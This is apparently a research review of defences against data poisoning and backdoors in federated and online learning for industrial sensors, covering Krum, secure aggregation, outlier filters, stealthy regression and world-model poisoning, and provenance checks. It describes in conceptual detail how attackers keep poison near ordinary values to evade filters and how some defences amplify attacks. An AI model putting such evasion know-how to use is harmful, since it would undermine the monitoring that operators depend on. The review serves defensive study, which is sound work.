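Most tests of these rules use images, but *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated sensor readings from jet engines run to failure. Four operators, each with data from 50 engines, trained a shared model to predict an engine's remaining life and classify its fault. Some operators' engines had one kind of fault and others' had two. One malicious operator planted a backdoor that hid a failure when certain sensor values appeared.

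With plain averaging, the backdoor worked 94.9% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean readings hardly changed. Krum cut the backdoor's success to roughly a tenth of that. The median and the trimmed mean are the same rule here, because dropping the highest and lowest of four values and averaging the other two gives the median.

When two of the four operators colluded, the median and trimmed mean failed as completely as plain averaging, and only Krum resisted the attack. Krum's success may depend on how the simulated attackers behaved. With four updates and one expected attacker, the standard version of Krum scores each update by its distance to the nearest other update. If two attackers sent identical updates, that distance would be zero, so Krum should choose one of them.

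Krum also loses most of the benefit of learning together, because it keeps only one operator's update. Mitra and colleagues recovered part of that benefit by letting each operator keep its own final layers. This closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between training alone and pooling all the data, but gave no protection against the backdoor. Adding Krum for the shared layers reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who altered only a few critical layers would probably get past Krum.

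### How many devices can an attacker control?

One malicious operator in four might be realistic for a small consortium. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been assuming similar shares of malicious devices for huge fleets, where they make no sense. Google trains its phone keyboard with federated learning, and a quarter of its about one billion installations would be 250 million phones.

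They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who poisons local data and 0.01% for one who forges updates. For the keyboard, that would still be a million phones for the first attacker and 100,000 for the second. They based these limits on surveys and expert discussions, and they assumed the operator already keeps fake devices out. The table gives their results with plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

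| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Forged updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates), the attacks lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point at these shares. Clipping protected the model about as well as the other two rules and needs far less computation. Krum, for example, has to compare every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 devices. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each device can contribute was also effective against data poisoning.

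Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the good results for plain averaging by the way the server picks devices. If one device in 10,000 is compromised and each round uses 25, the server picks an attacker about once in 400 rounds. But a single forged update can then ruin the model, and the study recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A model that reached 82.9% and then collapsed would still score 82.9%. That may be acceptable for an operator who stops training and releases the best version. A model that learns from live data for years will eventually receive the forged update, so plain averaging is less safe for it than the table suggests. (The CIFAR-10 simulation also had only 1,000 devices, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a device, so the experiment can only have approximated this share.)

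The study covers only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Its appendix mentions an earlier attack in which one compromised device made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a single chosen example every time.

Later work supports the conclusion about data poisoning. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), poisoning reduced accuracy by less than 0.2% when the attacker manipulated fewer than 5% of the devices.

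The conclusion about forged updates is more disputed. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, reject the idea that plain averaging is enough. They argue that an attacker doesn't need to coordinate a network of hijacked devices, because malware spread through a bad software update could forge a model update on each device independently. With 20% of devices compromised, their attack lowered accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by 81 points under plain averaging and by 12 to 15 points under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Four newer defences did little better than averaging, with losses of 79 to 81 points. FLTrust did best, with a loss of 7 points. Compromising 5% of devices was enough to defeat five of the defences.

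MNIST was a hard dataset for the attacker. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which they consider inherently robust, and 40% used simple attacks. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore fail on other datasets, and one that fails even on MNIST has a serious weakness.

The two sides disagree mainly about how many devices an attacker can compromise. Mouri and colleagues show what happens when 5% or 20% of devices are compromised, but they describe a hypothetical scenario for how an attacker would reach that share. Neither side's figures fit industrial sensors very well. In a plant with 200 sensors, one compromised sensor is already 0.5% of the total. If all the sensors run the same flawed software, an attacker might go from controlling none of them to controlling nearly all, and then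 the median wouldn't help either.

FLTrust may suit machines better than phones. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping trusted data on the server goes against the purpose of federated learning, but a pump manufacturer can record its own pumps on a test bench without collecting anything from customers. The recordings would have to cover the right mix of conditions, though. On the shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.91% to 61.9% when the trusted data had a more uneven mix of classes.

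### When the server can't see single updates

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates, so that it can't reconstruct anyone's data from an individual update. In a common version, each pair of devices shares a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

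Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 1, 1 and −20. A and B share the secret number 40, A and C share −65, and B and C share 12. In each pair, the first device adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it. A sends 1 + 40 − 65 = −24, B sends 1 − 40 + 12 = −27, and C sends −20 + 65 − 12 = 33. The sum is −18, as it would be without the secret numbers, but the server can't detect that C's update was the extreme one.

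Hiding individual updates from the server rules out most of the defences above. In the example with ten devices, the server learns only that the sum is −11, so it can calculate the mean of −1.1 but not the median, and it can't measure the distances that Krum uses. Clipping would have to happen on the devices, where an attacker who forges updates can skip it. A device could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit, but this takes extra computation, which may be too much for a small sensor.

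The operator can compromise by applying secure aggregation within small groups. If the ten devices form five pairs, the server sees four pair averages of 1 and one of −9.5, and the median is 1 again. But three attackers in three different pairs would spoil three of the five averages and control the median. If the server saw all ten updates individually, attackers would need at least five devices to move the median at all. Larger groups hide each device better but let even fewer attackers control the median.

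The server can still test the combined model on its own data before releasing it. That would catch a collapse in accuracy, but not the backdoor in the engine model, and it wouldn't show which device to exclude. An operator who owns all the machines may decide that the machines' updates reveal little about anyone and leave secure aggregation off. That choice would be much harder to justify for wearables that record people's heartbeats and movements.

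## What has data validation been shown to stop?

Data validation catches faults and crude attacks well, but attackers who keep their false readings close to ordinary ones have evaded most of the checks researchers have tested against them. Data validation means checking the content of incoming data to decide whether the model may train on it. The simplest checks look at one record at a time, while more demanding ones compare it with clean data or other sensors' readings, or measure its effect on the model.

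### Format and range

A vibration node might send three numbers a minute, one for each axis. A program can reject any record with a missing axis, text in place of a number, a timestamp in the future, or a value higher than the accelerometer can report. These checks take little enough compute to run on every record.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for checking the data that its models train on. Hundreds of teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day, so automatic checks are practical for a large fleet. Google built the system to catch faults. According to the paper, errors in the input can cancel out any gain from faster or more accurate training.

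A range check can catch an accidental fault but miss a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose values that pass it. For example, if a software update makes a thermometer report Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a reading of 20 degrees becomes 68, and a check with limits of −10 and 50 rejects it. An attacker who knows those limits can send a false reading of 49, which the check accepts.

Range checks limit how far false readings can push a running average. But the false readings in the fan experiment came from a working sensor and looked like a real fault, so format and range checks would probably have accepted all of them.

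### Three ways to define an outlier

A statistical filter rejects readings that look unusual compared with normal data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) works out when such filters stop an attacker who can add a limited number of examples to the data stream and who knows the model, its training method and exactly how the filter works.

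The model is a simple classifier that updates after every accepted example. An example is a list of measurements x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Each update moves the parameters θ in the direction of y times x, and moves them further when the model gets the example wrong.

Suppose each reading has two measurements, scaled so that (0, 0) lies midway between the two classes. Faulty readings are labelled +1 and centre on (2, 0), and healthy ones are labelled −1 and centre on (−2, 0). After clean training, θ points to the right, so the model classifies readings on the right as faulty. To reverse its classifications, the attacker has to push θ to the left, for instance with readings on the left labelled "faulty".

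- The *norm filter* accepts any reading within a fixed distance R of (0, 0), whatever its label. If R is 4, a reading of (−4, 0) labelled "faulty" passes and pushes θ straight to the left.
- The *distance-to-centroid filter* accepts a reading only if it lies within a distance τ of the centre of its labelled class. If τ is 1, the first measurement of a "faulty" reading must be between 1 and 3. Every accepted reading then pushes θ to the right, so no number of them can reverse the model.
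- The *slab filter* also compares a reading with the centre of its class, but only along the line that joins the two centres. Here that means it restricts the first measurement and leaves the second free, up to an overall limit on size.

An honest reading labelled "faulty" at (2, 2.5) lies 2.5 from the centre of its class, so the centroid filter keeps it only if τ is at least 2.5. At that threshold, the filter also accepts a false reading at (−0.5, 0) labelled "faulty", and the attacker can push θ to the left in small steps. The slab filter does better here because it accepts the honest reading and can still reject the false one.

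This matters more when each reading contains many measurements, because small deviations add up. If each of 784 measurements differs from the centroid by 0.1, the whole reading lies 2.8 away from it. A centroid filter loose enough to keep such readings may be too loose to stop an attack.

### What the proofs guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved that the norm filter always lets the attacker bring the model close to any chosen target quickly. The number of false examples needed is at most about

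C log(λ/ε)

where λ is the length of the target's parameter vector, ε is how close the attacker wants to get, and C depends on the learning rate and R. The logarithm makes precision cheap. If every 10 false examples halve the remaining distance, 100 of them bring the model about 1,000 times closer. A smaller R increases C and slows the attack, but the filter then rejects more honest readings too.

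The centroid filter permits a fast attack when τ is larger than the distance from (0, 0) to the nearer class centre, which is 2 in the sketch. It then accepts small readings in every direction, so the attacker can always find one that pushes toward the target. It blocks the attack completely when every reading it accepts pushes away from the target. The slab filter works similarly but measures distances along its one line. For settings in between, the result depends on the details.

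Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an attacker who supplies readings that someone else labels. If the labels in the sketch are always correct, readings on the right count as faulty and those on the left as healthy, so no push goes to the left. Independent labelling would therefore prevent a reversal even without an outlier filter.

A filter that prevents a reversal can still allow other harmful changes. The slab filter would accept a reading of (1, 3) labelled "faulty", and enough of these could tilt the line that divides the two classes. The tests of how fast an attacker could reach a target all used an exact reversal of the clean model as the target, so they don't measure how much harm a tilt could do.

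### Tests with a tenth of the stream poisoned

The experiments used breast cancer records with 9 measurements each, film reviews converted to 100 numbers each, and two sets of 784-pixel images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. None of these four datasets came from sensors in the field.

In the first set of tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 false examples at the end of the stream. The slab filter could block the reversal even when it was loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The norm filter was the weakest. The theory did not predict exactly when attacks would succeed, partly because an attack that is fast in principle can still need more examples than the attacker has.

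The second set was closer to a live system. The model made predictions while it learned, the attacker knew only the data that had already arrived, and false examples filled a random 10% of positions in the stream. Wang and colleagues set each filter to keep 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean examples and counted the model's mistakes on clean data.

Models usually made the fewest mistakes when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the data. Stricter filters removed too much of what the model needed to learn, and looser ones let in too much poisoned data. The slab filter did best on all four datasets. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on three but not on the film reviews.

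Even the better filter settings discard some legitimate data. A filter that keeps 90% of clean readings discards the other 10%, which are the unusual ones. In a machine monitor, these may include the early signs of a fault.

### When poisoning outpaces learning

The attacks did the least damage on the breast cancer records and the most on the film reviews. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial cases. In both, the learner uses the norm filter and the attacker may add one false example for every ten clean ones.

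In the easy case, each input is either 1 or −1, and its sign determines the label. Every honest example contains everything the model has to learn, so training on one quickly repairs the damage from a false example. The attacker can't make the model misclassify more than 10% of the clean examples.

In the hard case, there are 10,000 measurements, and each honest example has a value for only one of them. An honest example therefore gives the model information about only one of its 10,000 parameters, while a false example can change all of them at once. The attacker has a more than 99% chance of being able to make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples.

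The filter and the attacker's share of the data are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict the damage. A pump monitor that uses a few summary figures to tell apart clearly separate healthy and faulty states is probably closer to the easy case. One that learns to distinguish many similar faults from a full frequency spectrum may be closer to the hard one.

### Where the clean data comes from

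These results for the centroid and slab filters assume that the operator sets the filter using clean data that the attacker can't influence. In the sketch, a centroid filter with a τ of 1.5 accepts "faulty" readings whose first measurement is between 0.5 and 3.5. If the attacker supplied a fifth of the "faulty" examples used to set it, all at (−3, 0), the centre would move from (2, 0) to (1, 0), and the filter would accept values down to −0.5, which push θ the wrong way.

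Recalculating the centres from incoming data would let the attacker move the filter, as in the one-number model, but fixed centres go out of date when a machine ages or is repaired. The operator therefore needs new clean data from time to time from outside the stream, such as a technician's own measurements.

### False readings in the ordinary range

Filters that look for large errors assume that poisoned examples have larger errors than honest ones. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false for regression models, which predict a number, such as a machine's remaining life, rather than a class. The researchers argue that connected devices often share the same flaw, so an attacker can compromise many of them with little extra effort and change each reading only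 slightly.

Their attacker chooses false examples that make the following as large as possible:

α L(V; w) − (1 − α) R

- L(V; w) is the error on held-out clean data V of a model with parameters w, after it has trained on the poisoned data.
- R is the risk of detection, which the attacker estimates from how far the false examples lie from a band around the clean model's predictions.
- α sets the balance. At 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at 0.1 almost only about staying hidden.

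Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not which defence the operator uses. Their data covered loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use.

Without a defence, stealthier examples did less damage. But with α at 0.1, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than using no defence. Even with α at 1, some defences helped only when the poisoned share of the data was low, for instance below 15%.

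One of those defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the examples with the smallest errors. A simple average shows how this can make an attack worse. Suppose seven genuine readings are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, with an average of 0.40. An attacker adds three readings of 0.59, which raises the average to about 0.46. If the software drops the three readings farthest from 0.46, it drops 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, all of them genuine. The average of the rest is about 0.50, so the defence has increased the attacker's effect by about two thirds, even though it was set to drop exactly as many readings as the attacker added.

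The researchers propose an alternative, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects examples outside a band based on that uncertainty. Poison that conflicts with the honest data widens the band, so BayesClean is less likely to discard honest examples. It doesn't need a trusted dataset or an estimate of how much data is poisoned. It did better than most other defences once poisoned examples made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data. However, nobody tried to design an attack against BayesClean, and the tests excluded concept drift.

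### Poisoning a robot's predictions

Hu, Sun and Zheng (*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, 2026) found a similar weakness in world models. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, and a robot uses it to choose what to do. The researchers took models trained on a million clean records of simulated movement and trained them further on 5,000 new records, 10% of which the attacker could alter. Each record contains a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The attacker changed only the model's internal representation of the situation that followed.

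The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that still predicts fairly accurately, then alters the records so that ordinary training moves the real model towards it. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the changes about as large as the original model's normal prediction errors.

Across 12 simulated tasks, average performance fell by between 4% and 25%. The largest drop was for a running robot dog, whose score went from 637 to 478. The average difference between the recorded outcomes and the original model's predictions barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. (This average also covers the 90% of records that the attacker left alone, so it understates the change in the altered ones.)

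An operator could look for poisoned data by adding up prediction errors along each recorded movement, so that many small errors in a row trigger an alert. Hu and colleagues tested such a detector on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. Its score was the probability that it would rank a poisoned movement as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.864 against a crude version of the attack and 0.509 against the stealthy one. At the chosen alert threshold, it caught 40% of the crude poison and 8% of the stealthy.

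A TRIM-style defence made the damage worse in a walking task. The researchers suspect that it removed clean records, as in the example of the ten readings.

These attackers usually knew the model's parameters, and the tests took place in simulation. Adding clean records without adding poisoned ones weakened the attack. Hu and colleagues didn't test detectors designed for this kind of poison, so a better detector may exist.

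### Agreement with other sensors and with physics

A reading can look normal on its own and still contradict others. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and its flow meters show 3 litres a second going in and 1 litre a second going out. The level should rise by 6 centimetres a minute, so if the gauge shows it falling, at least one of the three sensors must be wrong.

The operator can set this rule in advance, so retraining can't change it. But the rule has to allow for sensor error. If the flow readings could together be off by 0.05 litres a second, an attacker could hide a false change in level of 9 centimetres an hour. An attacker who also controls the flow meters can make all three readings agree.

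When a system has many sensors, software can try to find those giving false readings and keep the rest. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) describes methods that do this before another program estimates how the system changes over time. The methods train only on data without attacks. They don't need to know how many sensors the attacker controls, and they allow for an attacker who switches to different sensors at every step.

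In the cases tested, the simpler method was as accurate, to two decimal places, as a program told which sensors were false. These tests assumed an attacker who didn't know how the protection worked. Against an attacker who does, the paper recommends a more complex method. The researchers couldn't find suitable measured data, so it is unclear how well either method handles ordinary sensor faults and drift.

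### Does the label fit the reading?

Labels can also contradict readings. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for such contradictions in movement data from phones and smartwatches. The researchers changed the activity labels, for instance from "sitting" to "jogging", then asked the language model whether the label matched the movement and, if not, what the right label was. The prompt told the model to act as an expert and reason step by step.

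The table gives the range of results over three datasets. The share corrected counts only the false labels that the model had detected.

| Language model | Detected, with no examples | Corrected, with no examples | Detected and corrected, with three examples per activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% | 100% |

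The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because every label in the test was false, so a program that called everything poisoned would also have detected 100%. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini without examples look somewhat like that, since the models flagged nearly every label but seldom named the right activity. The test therefore can't show how many honest labels the models would have changed. It was also small, with 30 combinations of true and false labels per dataset, and even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with missing nearly one in ten.

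An older method, which labels each reading according to the most similar ones in its training data, did about as well when it had plenty of clean examples. It identified every activity with 99% or 100% accuracy in about a hundredth of a second, but it had trained on 40,915 examples of each activity, while the language models needed at most three. An operator without much labelled data might therefore prefer a language model. But Mithsara and colleagues point out that using a remote one adds delay and communication overhead and means sending people's movement data to another company.

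The attacker in these tests changed only the labels. If they had also altered the readings to match, this check would have found nothing.

### Training on attacked examples

The best results for adversarial training in *Online AutoML* look much weaker next to the study's other results. The software applied the kind of attack being tested to each batch, then trained on both the original and attacked versions. The next table gives the F1 scores of the learner that did best against flipped labels.

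| Share of training labels flipped | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.911 | 0.124 |
| 40% | 0.391 | 0.191 |
| 100% | 0.049 | 0.904 |

The defence helped only when every label was wrong. In the other two cases, it did worse than no defence, and using it when there was no attack would have ruined a working model. One likely reason is that the data seem to have only two classes, so flipping a false label corrects it. The extra examples would then have had the right labels when every original label was wrong, but the wrong labels when there was no attack.

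The score of 0.904 isn't high for this dataset either. The reported accuracies imply that about 94% of the test records belonged to one class, so assigning every record to that class would score 0.914.

The results for noise were better but uneven. Adversarial training raised one learner's score from 0.709 to 0.921 when 40% of the data was poisoned, but when all of it was poisoned, the learner scored 0.933 with the defence and 0.937 without it. Drift alarms did little to help find the poisoned records. None coincided with a record whose label the attack had flipped, and in one of the noise tests only 1 of 24 alarms coincided with an altered record.

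### How much the attackers knew

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once the attacker learns how it works, so the results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Defence | What the attacker did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mithsara and colleagues | Language models that check labels | Changed labels in a fixed way |
| *Online AutoML* | Adversarial training | Flipped labels or added noise at random |
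| *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* | Removal of false sensors, simpler method | Controlled some sensors but didn't know the defence |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | TRIM, BayesClean and others | Knew the model and tried to stay hidden, but didn't know the defence |
| Hu and colleagues | Error detector and a TRIM-style defence | Usually knew the model and tried to stay hidden, but didn't tailor the attack to each defence |
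| Wang and colleagues | Norm, centroid and slab filters | Knew the filter, the model and the training method |

The slab filter has the strongest positive result because it worked against an attacker who knew the filter. However, that result covers only a simple two-class model and requires clean data. The failures in regression and world models are harder to dismiss than the successes against fixed attacks, because the attackers in the failed cases succeeded without knowing the defence.

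### Testing a batch before accepting it

The most demanding check measures the effect of new data on the model instead of inspecting the data themselves. The operator trains a copy of the model on the new batch, tests it on trusted examples, and accepts the batch only if the copy does no worse than the current model. Hu and Duan also measure effects on the model, but they compare consecutive updates and use no trusted examples.

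DUTI, a related defence in the regression study, looks for the training examples that most increase the model's error on a small trusted set. It generally did well against the stealthy attacks but did poorly on the house-price data. This suggests that trusted examples can reveal poison that looks ordinary, at least when those examples resemble the data the model will work on.

The attack also changed the world models in ways that a test might detect. In the pushing task, the model's average prediction error during operation rose from 0.080 to 0.171. For the running dog it rose only from 0.052 to 0.064, although the dog's performance suffered most. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring during operation to be late, because the robot may already have done harm by then. An operator could avoid this delay by testing the updated model in a simulator before release.

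Some attacks would pass even this check. A backdoor has no effect on trusted examples that don't contain its trigger. The hidden phase of Pang and colleagues' accumulative attack lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 updates, which would be about five more mistakes on a trusted set of 400 examples.

Small losses can also add up. If the operator accepts every batch that lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, 100 batches could lower it by nearly 10 points without any of them failing the test. Comparing each new model with a fixed older version would reveal the total loss. But after a repair, the older version and the old trusted examples no longer match the machine, so a correct update could fail the test until the operator collects new examples.

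## What do provenance checks prove, and can a poisoned update be undone?

Provenance checks can prove which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading is true. Provenance records, which show where data came from and what has happened to it, also let the operator judge a device by everything it has sent. If the device turns out to be compromised, the operator can use them to find which models were trained on its data. Undoing the effect on those models is harder. In the tests so far, only retraining without the poisoned data has worked dependably, and only when the operator had found nearly all of it.

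### From the device's key to the model file

Suppose a vibration node on a pump reports a level of 0.42 at 10:00. The node signs each message with a private key, which is a secret number. The operator has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If somebody changes the 0.42 to 0.52 in transit, the signature no longer matches. The signature also covers the time and a message counter, so an attacker can't record a genuine message and later pass it off as a new one.

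Attestation is cryptographic evidence of a device's identity and the software it runs. When the device starts, a protected part of its chip computes a hash of the software and signs the hash. The operator then compares it with the hash of the approved version.

The operator then enters the reading in an intake log. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so a change to an old entry would alter every hash after it. The latest hash has to be stored where the attacker can't change it, or they could alter an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow.

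To make changes to a training dataset detectable, software can hash every record, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash, called the Merkle root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. Proving that a particular reading belongs to a dataset of a billion records takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that also hash the preprocessing scripts, the training settings and the finished model into the root, then publish it on a distributed ledger.

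| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key and signature | Somebody with this device's key signed exactly these figures | Whether a thief has copied the key |
| Timestamp and counter | The message is not a copy of an earlier one | Whether the device's clock is right |
| Attestation | The device started with the approved software | Whether an attacker has since exploited a flaw in that software |
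| Intake log | Nobody has changed or removed the entry since it arrived | Whether the reading was already false, and which readings never arrived |
| Dataset version | The dataset contains exactly these records | Whether a model should learn from them |
| Model version | The model file is the one that the training record names | Whether the training ran as the record describes |

The last gap matters when another company runs the training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a signed record for every step from data preparation to release. The steps run on processors that isolate the software and certify which software is running, so a contractor who altered the dataset between two steps would leave a mismatch in the records. The paper cites earlier work that ran language models on such processors with less than 10% overhead. The design doesn't cover physical attacks on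 the hardware.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a system that can prove that training did or did not use particular data. An operator could use this to show a customer that a model was not trained on data from a recalled batch of sensors. Earlier cryptographic proofs of training took a lot of computation, and some worked only for tiny models.

### A working sensor in manipulated surroundings

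A false reading can pass every check in the table. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an environmental regulator that installs gas sensors around factories. The regulator trains a model on the sensor readings to learn how each chemical affects the city's air, then uses the model to set emissions limits.

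One factory emits large amounts of a harmful chemical. Its managers release some of it beside the sensors on days when they expect the city's air to be very good. High levels of the chemical then coincide with clean air in the training data, so the model fails to learn that the chemical is harmful.

In the example, nobody has tampered with the sensors. Each one signs its data using a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a key that no other sensor can forge. The signature is valid, the software is the approved version, and the log is intact. The reading is correct for the air at the sensor but doesn't represent what the factory normally emits.

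Cryptography can't solve this problem, here or in the fan experiment, because the manipulation happens before there is any data to sign. The regulator would need an inspection or a second sensor that the factory doesn't control.

### Judging a device by everything it sends

Signatures still help against the factory, because they tie its false readings to their source. Its managers can probably manipulate the sensors at their own site but not those at every other factory. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that relies on this limit. The filter groups incoming data by origin, such as device, location or software version. For each group, it trains one model with the group's data and one without, then tests both on trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, the filter removes the whole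 group.

One false reading in a thousand may change a model too little to measure, but a hundred from the same device can have a visible effect. Grouping also saves computing time, because the filter trains a model only once or twice per group. An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests readings individually and has to train a model at least once for each reading.

The researchers tested the filter on simulated devices that each sent either only honest data or only poisoned data. The table shows the accuracy of a two-class model when each device sent 50 readings. Guessing would score 50%.

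| Compromised devices | No defence | RONI | Provenance filter | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The filter recovered much of the lost accuracy when 20% to 50% of the devices were compromised. At 10%, which is already a high share for a large fleet, it did slightly worse than no defence. Wrongly removing an honest device discards all of its data, and Baracaldo and colleagues note that such mistakes have a very large effect.

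To reduce these mistakes, the 2018 version first measures how much the model's accuracy changes when the filter removes a group known to be honest. It runs 20 such trials, then removes only groups whose effect exceeds the trial average by more than one standard deviation. This threshold seems too low for a big fleet. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest devices would exceed it, or 1,600 in a fleet of 10,000. The operator can raise the threshold but would then miss more of the poison.

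Removing one device from a large fleet may also make no measurable difference. In that case, the researchers suggest testing each device's data together with 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups and repeating the test several times.

### How much trusted data the filter needs

With about 1,000 readings from ten honest and two compromised devices, the 2017 filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and it came close to perfect detection with 280. The 2018 version needed at least 100 to do better than no defence and came close to perfect detection with 380.

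In a second test, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted examples were enough to help and 150 gave nearly perfect results. But the whole training set had only 120 examples, so an operator with 150 trusted ones could have trained on those instead.

The filter can also work without trusted data. It splits every device's readings into a training part and a test part, then leaves a device's own readings out of the test when judging that device, so that a compromised device's readings can't help it pass. In one small simulation, removing the poison from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78% because the test still contained poisoned examples. After those were removed too, accuracy rose to 93%, and the filter identified the compromised source. On the digits, this version helped only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

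Two compromised devices can protect each other from a check that removes one device's data and measures the change in accuracy. In a simulation with one measurement and a true boundary between the classes at 0, device A sent false readings that helped move the learned boundary to 4.54. Device B sent readings with the same false label that lay between the true boundary and the learned one. Removing A's data moved the boundary back, so the model's answers no longer matched B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A look honest.

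The filter could still catch B, so Baracaldo and colleagues recommend checking every device again whenever the filter removes one. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of devices, so a fleet of 10,000 would need 100 million checks.

These results show that knowing where data came from can make a filter much more effective, but the simulated fleets were simpler than real ones. Data from a pump of an unusual design might lower the model's accuracy on trusted examples from ordinary pumps, and the filter would remove that data as if it were poisoned. The filter could also miss a backdoor, as could any test on trusted examples that lack the trigger.

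The regulator would do better to group readings by factory than by sensor, because a factory's managers can manipulate all its sensors at once.

### What it costs to track every record

Most tools for managing training data record the origin of whole files or datasets. If one device is compromised, the operator may have to discard a file that also contains readings from thousands of uncompromised devices. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that tracks individual records. When software writes a record to the training file, the tool stores the record's hash, its sources and their authors. The operator can later mark an author as withdrawn and get an exact list of the affected records.

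Xue tested it on 219,555 Wikipedia pages. Deleting whole datasets removed 101 times as much data as necessary, compared with 1.3 times when deleting individual records. Tracking reduced processing speed by 1.3% to 4.0% with one data-processing library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another.

The same design should work with devices in place of authors. A record can have several sources, which suits a gateway that combines readings from several sensors. But the overhead could be higher for very small records. The fan monitor's verdict was 20 bytes long, and a standard hash takes 32. An operator could avoid this by hashing an hour of readings together, though the tool would then identify the hour rather than the reading. The tool also can't recover an origin that nobody recorded.

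Tracking provenance through the training calculation itself takes much longer. *ProvQML* (2026) does this for models that run as database queries. In one test, it took 272.80 seconds to train a simple classifier with 57 input features, while a similar system without provenance tracking took 54 seconds.

### What the security agencies recommend

The NSA guidance of May 2025, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA helped write, recommends most of these measures. CISA's accompanying notice of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the guidance.

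The guidance asks operators to keep a signed, append-only provenance database. Whoever changes a piece of data should sign the new version with a quantum-resistant signature. Operators should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

The guidance reports no tests of how much poisoned data its recommended measures stop. It states that signed metadata can't establish whether a file's content is "true".

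The guidance could mislead sensor operators where it describes slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be attacks. That may hold for crude attacks, but the attackers on the water-plant detectors moved in small steps to avoid an alert, and a routine repair can change a pump's vibration in an hour.

### Testing an update before it takes over

An operator can avoid having to undo some poisoned updates by testing each new model before it makes any decisions. A model that updates itself in service leaves no time for this test. If it learns from a reading every second and a monitor needs a minute of predictions to notice a problem, the model will have updated 60 more times by then. Even a monitor that runs after every update can be too late, because a single update collapsed the model in Pang and colleagues' attack. The damaged model may already have opened a valve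 or silenced an alarm before the monitor raises an alert.

The operator can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until an updated copy passes a test on trusted examples, though the model then adapts to real changes more slowly.

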